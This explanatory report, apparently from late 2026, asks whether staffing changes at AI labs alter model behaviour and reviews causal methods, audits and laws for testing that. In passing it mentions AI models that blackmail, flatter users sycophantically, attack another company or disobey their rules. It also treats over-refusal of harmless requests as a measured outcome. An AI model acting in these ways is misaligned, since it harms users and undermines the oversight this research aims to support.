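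The same management might have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra however the company was organised, because other circumstances had also changed since 2025. Test results supported the 2026 warning, whereas the testers of 2025 had none. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had also attacked another company, members of Congress were demanding answers, and a share sale was approaching, so a second incident would have harmed OpenAI far more than a sycophantic chatbot did.

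A company can stop more launches than before even as its safeguards get worse. Suppose that in one year it develops one model with a serious fault and has an 80% chance of stopping its launch. Two years later its models are more capable and harder to control, so four have serious faults, and the chance of stopping each has fallen to 50%. The expected number of stopped launches rises from 0.8 to 2 a year, and the expected number of faulty launches rises from 0.2 to 2. Someone reading the news would think the company had become more cautious, at least until the faults came to light. The two decisions at OpenAI are therefore strong evidence that someone there can still stop a model, but only weak evidence that its safeguards haven't weakened.

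Anthropic's decision in November fits the weakening story even less well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He said that no incident had prompted this. The decision came twelve weeks after Coxon resigned, and Coxon's posts may have contributed, since Axios counted more than 115 million views within a day or so. But people in the industry were already pressing for a slowdown. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, and Amodei had also called for the industry to slow.

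Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It also doesn't change any existing Claude model. As evidence about staffing, the delay mostly shows that a company can lose well-known safety researchers and become more cautious in the same year.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers whose work made today's AI possible, called on the researchers he had trained, and those who had learned from his work, to leave too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't expect executives or governments to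 step in soon enough. He urges worried researchers to move to organisations that don't answer to shareholders, such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded, to which he says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

Bengio concedes that people who stay have access to far more information and resources. He has an interest in the question because he is recruiting for LawZero, but his argument does not depend on that interest.

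A harsher version appears in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning the training of more powerful models, and does not address the hard problems. If a safety researcher made Claude noticeably better behaved, someone who wants staff to stay would count that as evidence of success. On the post's view, it may be part of the harm, because a well-behaved model sells and the revenue funds the next one.

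*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), published a year earlier, gives the fullest answer from the other side. In it, Carlsmith explains his decision to leave a grant-making foundation to help design Claude's character and constitution. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan and that a wiser world would not let any of them, including Anthropic, build superintelligence now. He disagrees with Bengio about what one person can do in the meantime.

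Carlsmith himself raises the objection most relevant to models. Most of the risk of catastrophe may come from AI systems that disobey their rules, in which case writing better rules helps very little. He gives this some weight, but replies that many cases fall between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience, that the content of the rules also matters for other dangers such as misuse by people seeking power, and that documents like this may matter in unforeseen ways. The experiments on constitutions partly support him, because training on texts about Claude's constitution reduced blackmail, though Lindsey later doubted how far such training generalises.

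Carlsmith's own case is about the closest the public record comes to showing that a hire changed a model's rules. He started in mid-November 2025, and Anthropic credits him with helping to write the constitution it published in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of his arrival, so Anthropic must have trained it on an earlier text, much of which Richard Weiss extracted. Someone could compare the two texts and then test Opus 4.5 and later models on whatever had changed, but this would not show which changes Carlsmith made or whether his colleagues would have made them anyway.

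Carlsmith feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm. He doesn't think this question settles whether he should work there, because a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation. In reply to people who would rather restrain AI companies from outside, he says the companies are well placed to take some of the most useful steps, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. He accepts that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the field's talent, that it must approve what he publishes about his work there, and that holding its equity could bias him.

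When Hubinger and Marks replied to Coxon, neither offered much of a defence of staying. Marks gave commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as the companies' reasons for continuing. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. In a bleaker account, which Bengio quotes from Time, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can.

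The fear that less careful people will replace those who leave is central to the dispute, and how serious that concern is depends on the job. A person's effect on a model is the difference between their work and their replacement's. That difference may be large for someone who drafts a constitution or can veto a launch, because few people hold such posts and judgement matters in them, but it is small for a tester whose warnings managers ignore. One resignation hardly changes the average opinion in a large company, but if everyone who shared Bengio's view left at once, those who remained would be less worried about risk, and they would choose the next recruits.

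Staff can take a third option and speak out while staying in their jobs. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau urge employees to say so openly if they would prefer a ban on the most powerful AI. Hubinger and Marks have partly done this and kept their jobs. Speaking out may be harder at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that their dismissal in October has made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

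The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he would serve on the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch. He does not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". A seat on that committee affects *w* directly, so it tests the case for working inside a lab better than another research post would.

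Christiano asks the world to judge OpenAI and its rivals by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to judge this way because outsiders cannot test a model that OpenAI never released.

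## Attributing a change in behaviour to a change in the organisation

Suppose the head of a lab's safety team resigns in March, and the model the lab releases in June refuses fewer requests than the one before. The resignation caused the drop only if the June model would have refused more had that person stayed. Nobody can test that other model, because the lab never built it, so a researcher has to estimate how it would have behaved. The available methods all rest on assumptions that tend not to hold at AI labs.

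Statisticians describe the problem with two potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is the refusal rate of the model that the lab released after the staff change, and *Y*(0) is the rate its model would have had on the same date without the change. The effect of the change is

τ = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

The researcher can measure how a model behaves after a reorganisation, *Y*(1), but has to estimate how it would have behaved without one, *Y*(0). Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, use this notation to survey methods for studying events that affect only one or a few places. A reorganisation at an AI lab is one such event.

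The researcher also has to decide what "without the change" means. Comparing the June model with one made under the old head of safety would measure the whole effect of the resignation, while comparing it with one made under an equally cautious successor would measure the effect of the company's choice of replacement. Some changes also happen at the same time. In July 2026, as Stan reported, OpenAI's head of safety left just as the company merged safety with research, so an outsider could at best estimate their combined effect.

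### What else could have changed the model

Between two releases a lab changes much more than its staff, and several of those changes could lower a refusal rate.

| Rival cause | How it could lower refusals | What would help to separate it from the staff change |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | A more capable model may see that a question about killing a computer process is harmless | Comparing models built on the same base |
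| New training data | Fresh ratings may reward fuller answers | Records of what the lab added, when and at whose request |
| Commercial strategy | Managers may want a chatbot that turns away fewer customers | Decisions dated before the staff change |
| Law and politics | A government may object to refusals on political subjects | Comparing countries or subjects that the pressure did not reach |
| User complaints | Staff may relax a rule that annoys people | Checking whether only the unpopular refusals disappeared |

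New training data is a rival explanation for a change in a model's behaviour only if the lab would have used that data without the staff change. If a new head of post-training chose the data, then the staff change affected the model through the data. In that case, a researcher who compared only models trained on the same data would remove the effect they were looking for.

A resignation can also easily precede a change in behaviour by coincidence. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traced the careers of about 60 leading figures across some 40 organisations, and found that the group who left OpenAI to found Thinking Machines Lab had been at OpenAI for three to four years on average. If a lab has twelve senior people who each stay three and a half years on average and leave independently, the chance that at least one leaves in the three months before a given release is about 58%. Resignations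 shortly before a change in behaviour would therefore be common even if they had no effect.

A change in policy can also be the cause of departures rather than their result. Fletcher and Khan describe how Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together around the end of 2020 because they disagreed with its approach to safety. When people resign over policy, departures will cluster around policy changes whether or not the departures influence the models. The dates sometimes show that the policy changed first, as at xAI, which loosened its rules on sexual content months before its safety staff announced that they were leaving.

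The dates of resignations and model releases are often misleading, because employees hear about a decision long before users see its result. Someone may resign in February over a decision that affects a model released in May. Attributing the change correctly requires the date of the decision, which companies rarely publish.

### Extending the old trend

One way a researcher can estimate *Y*(0) is from the lab's own past. In an interrupted time series, the researcher measures refusals at regular intervals, works out the trend before the staff change, and extends it past the change. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method on Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Using 59 months of hospital records, it estimates that the ban cut admissions for acute coronary events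 by 11%.

The equation, in the version that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published in a corrigendum, is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*

Here *T* is the time since measurements began, *T*₀ is the time of the event, and *X* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the trend before the event. β₂ is the jump at the event, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

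For example, a lab's refusal rate might start at 14% and fall by 0.1 percentage points a week. The lab reorganises in week 20, when the rate is 12%, and by week 30 the rate is 7%. On the old trend it would have reached 11% by then, so the estimated effect is −4 points, not the full 5-point fall since week 20. This could be an immediate drop of 3 points (β₂ = −3) plus an extra fall of 0.1 points a week for ten weeks (β₃ = −0.1). The 2016 version of the equation multiplied *X* by *T* instead of *T* − *T*₀. With the same data it would give β₂ = −1, which a reader could easily mistake for the immediate drop.

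The method needs a clear starting date, many measurements before and after it, and a decision in advance about the kind of change to expect. Italy's ban had a single starting date, but OpenAI's changes of July 2026 have several. On 9 July, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that the executive would leave on 24 July. The disputed break-up of the preparedness team came around the end of the month. A researcher who tried each date with several possible delays would probably find a combination that seemed to fit.

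Frequent measurements add less information than they appear to, because a model stays the same between updates. Fifty weekly measurements of five versions are closer to five observations than to 50. Comparing a model's behaviour with the trend from before an organisational change also cannot separate the effect of that change from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time, such as a new law.

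### Comparing with another lab

A second lab can help with simultaneous events, if they affect both labs equally. The difference-in-differences estimate is

τ̂ = (reorganised lab after − before) − (comparison lab after − before)

| Lab | Refusals before | Refusals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganised | 12% | 7% | −5 points |
| Comparison | 11% | 8% | −3 points |
| Difference | | | −2 points |

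Refusals at the comparison lab fell by 3 points without a reorganisation, so the estimated effect of the reorganisation is only 2 of the 5 points. This estimate depends on the assumption of "parallel trends", that refusals at both labs would have changed by the same amount without the reorganisation. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) reviews ways of dealing with possible violations of that assumption. The four percentages in this example can't confirm the assumption, but it would be more believable if the labs' refusal rates had moved together over many earlier releases.

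Chance also affects each of the four percentages. The variance of a refusal rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The 95% margin of error for the effect is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the four variances. With 500 prompts per measurement, the margin is about 5.1 points, so the effect could plausibly lie between −7.1 and +3.1 points. With 5,000 prompts, the margin is about 1.6 points and the range is −3.6 to −0.4, which excludes zero.

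Independence is an important condition. Kaplan asked each question about a model's self-interest or acceptance of oversight in six wordings but counted them as one unit, because answers to the same question tend to agree. According to *evalci* (2026), allowing for repeated samples of the same item can make standard errors more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report. Using the same prompts before and after makes standard errors smaller, because the researcher can look at which answers changed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both cases.

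| Prompts per measurement (illustrative) | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 500 independent prompts, new ones each time | 5.1 points |
| The same 500 prompts before and after | 3.0 points |
| 5,000 independent prompts, new ones each time | 1.6 points |
| 500 questions in ten wordings each, new ones each time | 3.8 points |

The second row assumes that the reorganised lab's new model answers 6% of the prompts that the old one refused and refuses 1% that it answered, and that the comparison lab's figures are 4% and 1%. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same question. Someone who treated those 5,000 prompts as independent would report a margin of 1.6 points and claim an effect, when the true margin is more than twice as wide.

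### One lab and one event

Using more prompts measures the same four models more precisely, but it doesn't show how much a lab's refusal rate would have changed between releases without a reorganisation. Suppose such changes have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two labs' changes then has a margin of about 8.3 points, even if the researcher measures every model perfectly. Sampling error raises the margin to 9.8 points with 500 prompts and 8.5 with 5,000, so an estimate of −2 would be unremarkable in either case. Real changes can be larger. Refusals of harmless prompts by Meta's small Llama models rose by ten points from one release to another and then fell by eight.

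Standard software can hide the problem of having too few affected units. Alvarez and colleagues simulated data with 100 unaffected units, one affected unit and no real effect. A common test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time, because a single affected unit contains no information about its own variability. With five affected units, the rate was still 15%.

A sounder test compares the reorganised lab's change with the change at each unaffected lab and counts how many of those changes were at least as large. It assumes that all the labs' rates vary to a similar degree. With *N*₀ comparison labs, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(*N*₀ + 1). One comparison lab gives a minimum of 0.5, however large the change. If one of the nine companies whose services Abraham and Bucknall examined were reorganised, comparing it with the other eight would give a minimum of 0.11.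 Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes about 20 comparison labs, and there aren't 20 companies that make comparable models.

Labs also influence one another. They publish rules and training methods, and any lab can test a rival's model on the day it comes out. If the comparison lab cut its refusals by 2 points because it was imitating the reorganised lab, the true effect in the worked example is −4 points, not the estimated −2.

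Labs share people and suppliers too. Chang notes that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic, and Fletcher and Khan trace the people behind nearly every major model back through OpenAI. They also note that Scale AI supplied training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time. If such a supplier replaced its raters, all three labs' models might change together. A difference-in-differences estimate comparing these labs would then subtract a real effect of staffing as if it were a background trend.

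### Following people who change labs

When someone moves between two labs, neither lab is an unaffected comparison for the other, but the move can still help a researcher estimate that person's effect. Suppose the person raises a model's refusal rate by θ wherever they work. When they move from lab A to lab B, A's rate falls by θ and B's rises by θ, so B's rate minus A's rises by θ − (−θ) = 2θ. The researcher can halve that change to estimate θ, but would report twice the true effect if they treated B as unaffected.

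This works only if the person does similar work at both labs and nothing else changes the gap. Jan Leike kept much the same job when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, but it concerned future AI systems, so ChatGPT's everyday refusals are a poor measure of his influence. His protest at OpenAI's priorities also suggests that the two companies were already diverging. Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way. The natural outcome to study in his case would be how OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities, but his role narrowed within six months.

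Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend checking, where possible, whether an effect reverses when the intervention ends. The return of Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz to OpenAI allows such a check. All three had led work on the post-training or optimisation of GPT-4o. They left for Thinking Machines Lab, whose founding began in October 2024, and went back together in January 2026. If their absence changed how OpenAI's models behaved, some of the change might disappear after their return. The check is rough because OpenAI had 15 months to learn to work without them, and they came back to train much more capable models.

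### Replaying settings and tracing decisions

A replay test, like the one the New York Times ran with Grok's old prompts, doesn't require a second lab. If a company has kept both the old model and the old prompt, it can test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new prompt, as in this invented example.

| Refusal rate | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 9% |
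| New model | 10% | 7% |

The new prompt lowers refusals by 3 points with either model, and the new model lowers them by 2 points with either prompt. In real results the two effects may not simply add up, because a new model can react differently to the same instruction. The researcher should also grade all the answers the same way. As Kaplan argues, a grader's biases cancel out if they are the same for both versions, unless the grader cannot detect any of the change.

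A replay leaves open who wanted the edit and whether anyone else would have made it. Process tracing deals with those questions by checking each step of the proposed chain against documents and testimony. Each piece of evidence changes the odds that the explanation is right:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of it if the explanation is false)

BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, describes several kinds of test for a proposed explanation. A hoop test checks for something that must be true if the explanation is right. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were wrong. A straw-in-the-wind test provides only weak evidence either way. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from a 50% belief that a staff change was the cause.

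| Test | Chance of the evidence if the staff change was the cause | Chance if it was not | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

A staff change can explain a decision only if it came first. This is a hoop test, meaning that failing it rules an explanation out but passing it adds little support, since many things happen before any given decision. The merger of OpenAI's Model Behavior team fails this test as an explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because it came later. Another hoop test is whether the people who left worked on the part of the system that changed.

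A smoking gun might be a record showing that the old head of policy rejected a proposal and the new one approved it a month later. Such a record is about as close as anyone could get to observing *Y*(0), the outcome if the old head had stayed. Outsiders can infer little from not finding one, because companies keep such records private.

The timeline matters as much as the tests. TASO's *Process tracing*, a guide for evaluators, recommends hypotheses specific enough to test and a timeline that goes back to when the supposed cause first appeared. Some hires are easy to date. Carlsmith, for example, named his new job and the month he would start in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, before he had begun. Other events are disputed. According to *The logic of process tracing tests in the social sciences*, the tests can help to establish that the initial event happened, as well as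 that it caused the outcome. The reported break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team, the subject of Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), needs to be established as an event before a change in behaviour can be attributed to it.

Ruling out a rival cause helps only if the two explanations compete. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) points out that two causes may exclude each other or contribute independently. A memo showing that managers wanted fewer refusals for commercial reasons would support the commercial explanation, but it would not show that a critic's departure had no effect. Had the critic stayed, they might have delayed or narrowed the change.

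### Hate speech on Twitter after the 2022 layoffs

No study has applied these designs to a staff cut at an AI lab, but researchers have studied a much larger cut at Twitter. Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022, and most of its workforce left within about a month. Twitter later had to give figures to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which published them in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

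| Measure | Before the purchase | After it, to 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 |
| Median response to a report about a tweet | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Median response to a report about a direct message | 16 hours | 28 hours |
| Share of hate speech reports that Twitter upheld | 0.86% | 0.75% |

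One would expect slower responses from an overloaded team. But hate speech reports also rose, from about 3,100 a day to about 3,800, so a team of the old size might have slowed down a little as well.

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) measured hate speech from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. They collected English-language posts containing slurs from a list, sampling five random five-minute windows a day, then used Google's Perspective software to remove posts that were not toxic or were mainly sexual. In a check of 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were clearly harmful. For comparison, they collected posts containing the ordinary words "thing", "any" and "tell".

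The estimated weekly number of hateful posts rose from 2,179 before the purchase to 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%. Without the worst week, the increase was 44%. Ordinary posts rose by 8%, so hateful posts increased by about 38% relative to general activity. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%.

The increase in hate speech is well supported, but the layoffs are a doubtful explanation for it. Hickey and colleagues call the cuts to the safety team a "tempting explanation" but don't adopt it, because hate speech began to rise just before Musk took over. Users may have been anticipating looser rules. The layoffs could have helped keep the level high afterwards, but they cannot have started the rise. Comparison with ordinary posts helps rule out a general increase in activity, but because those posts came from the same platform, they cannot show what would have happened if the company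 had kept its staff.

Twitter also changed its rules while it was cutting staff. Stray (2026), in *What Are the Politics of a Platform?*, recounts that within weeks Twitter stopped removing much hateful content and made it less visible instead, and let most suspended users return. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes the new leadership as reducing moderation capacity and relaxing enforcement together. A change of rules may be enough to change behaviour without any layoffs. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) used difference-in-differences and found less toxic posting after Parler, a smaller network, tightened its guidelines, though Parler had also been offline between the periods compared.

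The differences between types of hate speech also suggest that rules and politics played a part. Posts with homophobic slurs rose by about a third and those with racist slurs by 42%, while those with transphobic slurs rose by 260%. A shortage of moderators should have affected all three more evenly. But in April 2023, Twitter deleted its protections for transgender people, and an advertisement featuring a transgender woman led to a boycott of Bud Light beer.

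The effect of the takeover looks smaller or less certain in other measurements. Koo, Lukito and colleagues (2025) analysed 323,440 tweets about LGBTQIA+ people and found slightly more toxicity, insults and threats in the three months after the takeover. Stray adds that the number of posts is different from the number of times people see them. The analytics firm Sprinklr reported that toxic posts in early 2023 received a third as many views as other posts containing slurs. Outsiders lack the data to check whether total views of hate speech rose or fell.

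Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) made the most direct claim about staffing in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*. They found that most types of bot became more common in the first two months after the purchase, and thought the loss of the workers who removed them was a likely reason. In the longer study, randomly chosen accounts looked more like bots after the purchase, but accounts chosen in proportion to how much they posted did not differ significantly. If the effect of such a large cut is unclear on a platform with millions of public posts, the effect of a few people leaving an AI lab will be much harder to detect from a handful of releases.

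### Grading an attribution

A change in a model's behaviour cannot be attributed to a staff change if the decision that caused it was made earlier and did not anticipate the staff change. Otherwise, the strength of the attribution depends mostly on whether there is evidence of who made which decisions.

- Strong: dated internal records show that new staff made or approved a specific change that their predecessors had rejected or would have stopped, and a replay or retraining experiment shows that this change altered the model's behaviour.
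- Moderate: the behaviour changed on the subjects and in the direction that a researcher had predicted from the staff change, by more than models usually vary between releases, and comparable labs' models did not change in the same way. Testimony or documents place the decision after the staff change, but a common cause remains possible.
- Weak: a staff change and a change in behaviour happened within a few months of each other, and nobody outside the company knows who made the decision or when.

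## What an audit of the link could check

Firmly attributing a model's behaviour to a staffing change requires dated internal records, most of which AI companies keep private. An independent auditor could compare a company's claims with these records. The auditor could trace a change in a model's answers back to whoever decided on it, or start with a staff change and look for its effects. The first approach is better for explaining a known fault. The second, if applied to every reorganisation in a year, would also find those that made no difference, which nobody investigates at present.

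### The records and who can read them

| Record | What an auditor could learn | Who can see it now |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of the behaviour rules | What the company intended, and when that changed | The public, for OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution; drafts and comments are internal |
| History of the system prompt | When someone made each edit, and from which account | The public can read Grok's prompts and those of Anthropic's Claude apps, but not the discussion behind an edit |
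| Instructions to raters | Which answers raters had to favour | Staff and contractors, apart from leaks |
| Reward signals and their weights | What training encouraged | Staff |
| Test results | What reviewers knew before a launch | Staff; companies publish a selection |
| Warnings | Who noticed a fault and whom they told | Staff, apart from testimony and lawsuits |
| Launch approvals | Who decided, and on what evidence | Staff |
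| Organisation charts by date | Who held which job on the day of a decision | Staff; outsiders piece parts together from leaked memos and LinkedIn |

Public records are mostly useful for finding out when something changed. OpenAI keeps earlier editions of the Model Spec online, so anyone can compare them line by line. Companies also publish system cards, which describe safety tests and their results, with most major models. Neither record identifies who asked for a change.

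xAI's experience illustrates what one open record can do. When users found the line in Grok's prompt that protected Musk and Trump, Igor Babuschkin answered that "the system is working as it should", as Nolan reported. That is half right. Openness exposed the edit within days, but only after it had reached users, and xAI never published a log to support its account of who was responsible. After the "white genocide" incident three months later, xAI promised to put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where each edit to a file has a date, and to stop employees from changing them without review. An auditor could check the second promise by asking for the list of people who can edit the prompt. That list would be more useful than an organisation chart, on which a recent hire with the power to rewrite Grok's instructions would look like any other junior engineer.

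Rater instructions and reward weights matter more than the public records because a company can change either without changing its published rules, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

A company could also change its records before the auditor arrives. An easy precaution is for the company to lodge a cryptographic hash of each record, but not the record itself, with an outside body every day. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character. An auditor can later use the hashes to confirm that a launch approval has not changed since the day its hash was lodged, but they can't check decisions that nobody wrote down.

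### One refusal change, from detection to signature

Suppose an outside group sends a chatbot the same 400 questions about ordinary medicine doses every week. After a new version comes out on 20 April, refusals rise from 4% to 18%. Even if the questions had been new each time, the 95% margin of error on that 14-point rise would be about 4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The company lets in an auditor, who finds these records, all invented for this example.

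| Date | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Complaint log | A hospital reports that the chatbot gave a parent an adult dose for a child |
| 10 January | Comment on a proposed edit | The head of health policy rejects a stricter instruction to raters, because adults would lose answers about their own medicines |
| 30 January | Staff list | The head of health policy leaves, and a successor starts the next week |
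| 3 February | Complaint log | A second hospital reports a similar answer |
| 9 February | Rater instructions | The successor approves the stricter instruction |
| 14 April | Launch tests | The new model refuses 11% of harmless medical questions, and the company's limit is 8% |
| 15 April | Warning | A tester objects to the launch |
| 17 April | Launch approval | The vice president for product signs a waiver |

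The auditor first finds out which component caused the change in refusals. The company runs the 400 questions on all eight combinations of the old and new model, system prompt and filter. Refusals are 17% with the new model and the old prompt and filter, and 5% with the old model and the new prompt and filter, so the model accounts for about 13 of the 14 points.

The training records list three differences between the old model and the new one: ratings collected under the stricter instruction, a higher weight on the safety reward, and newer documents. The company trains three more copies of the new model, each with one of these differences reversed. Going back to the old ratings cuts refusals from 17% to 6%, while the other two reversals hardly change the rate. This is the most expensive step, so an auditor may have to accept the same experiment on a smaller model. That is weaker evidence,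 because the same data can affect a small model differently.

The edit history then shows that the new head approved an instruction that the old head had rejected a month earlier, after the first complaint. This is nearly conclusive evidence that the change of head mattered, but the second complaint came between the two decisions and might have changed the old head's mind as well. The auditor therefore looks for similar cases and finds five in which the old head refused to tighten a rule and another complaint followed. In one of them, the old head then agreed to tighten the rule. Five cases are few, but they make it more likely than not that the old head would have rejected the instruction again. The auditor also interviews the old head, who no longer depends on the company for a salary but may want to look consistent.

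The launch approval is a separate decision. The tests caught the problem and a tester objected, but the vice president overruled the tester. If the same vice president had signed most such waivers for years, the staff change in health policy would explain why the model learned to refuse, but the fault would have reached users because the company routinely waived objections in launch review. Someone outside the company would have known only that a policy head left in January and refusals rose in April.

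### Testing the reviewers

An auditor with access could also estimate *p*, the chance that reviewers spot a serious fault, and *w*, the chance that their warning stops the launch.

The auditor can estimate *w* from the log of warnings. If reviewers gave eight serious warnings in two years and the company launched every time, the best estimate of *w* is zero, and a value above about 31% would make that record unlikely. The auditor would also need to count warnings in chat messages, since staff may stop filing formal objections if managers ignore them.

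To estimate *p*, the auditor could train known faults into copies of a model and see how many the reviewers find. If they find 12 of 20, *p* is about 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 36% to 81%. If they find only 8 of 20 after a reorganisation, the drop could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 40% would take about 100 planted faults before the reorganisation and another 100 after it. That is a lot of work for reviewers who may already be short of time, but a company could spread it over a year and use the results to train new testers.

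### What the laws require

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models has a chapter on safety and security. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU chapter differ most on staffing.

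| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but linked to the binding AI Act |
| Internal governance | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance | Much the same as California | Companies assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, including the board |
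| Staff and resources | No minimum | No minimum | People with those responsibilities get suitable staff, money, information and computing power |
| Whistleblowers | Bans retaliation against certain safety staff and requires an anonymous internal channel | No protections of its own | Companies tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and do not retaliate |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so an auditor can check whether it does. If the framework promises that a committee reviews each launch, a launch without a review could breach the law. A company that revises its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. It may remove trade secrets from the published version, but it has to keep the full text for five years. None of these rules requires a company to employ a set number of testers or to report how many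 have left.

The EU code is the only one of the three that treats resources as a safety measure in itself. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys that ask whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and enough independence for the people who assess risks. The code does not bind companies or courts, but the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that the European Commission has indicated it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that signed and then halved its risk team might therefore have to explain why the remaining staff were enough.

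All three focus on very severe harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Flattering users or no longer answering questions about abortion falls far below that threshold. So even if labs complied fully, there would be no official record of most of the changes in refusals that researchers have measured.

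*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, helps to explain the gap. It found that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. Companies already published safety frameworks but had never published staffing levels. Much still depends on enforcement, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will influence AI governance well beyond the state.

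### Bills and pledges in late 2026

Congress has considered audits since at least June 2026, when two members of the House released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft combined mandatory third-party audits and whistleblower protections with a plan to override some state laws (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*). In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". The letter mentions whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserve attention. This ranking is questionable, because even an independent auditor learns a great deal from employees who are willing to talk.

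Three bills were on the table by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them.

| Bill | Who would check the models | Main power | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release, or limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approve each advanced model before release | No Republican sponsor |
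| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to an audit of the organisation. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so they would be present when a team shrank or a manager overrode a warning. The government could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which regulators could read as covering staffing. But evaluators whose task is to test models may have no right to see who approved the training data. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect in mid-2028, and by then today's staff and models may have been replaced several times.

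The companies' own pledges have earlier deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

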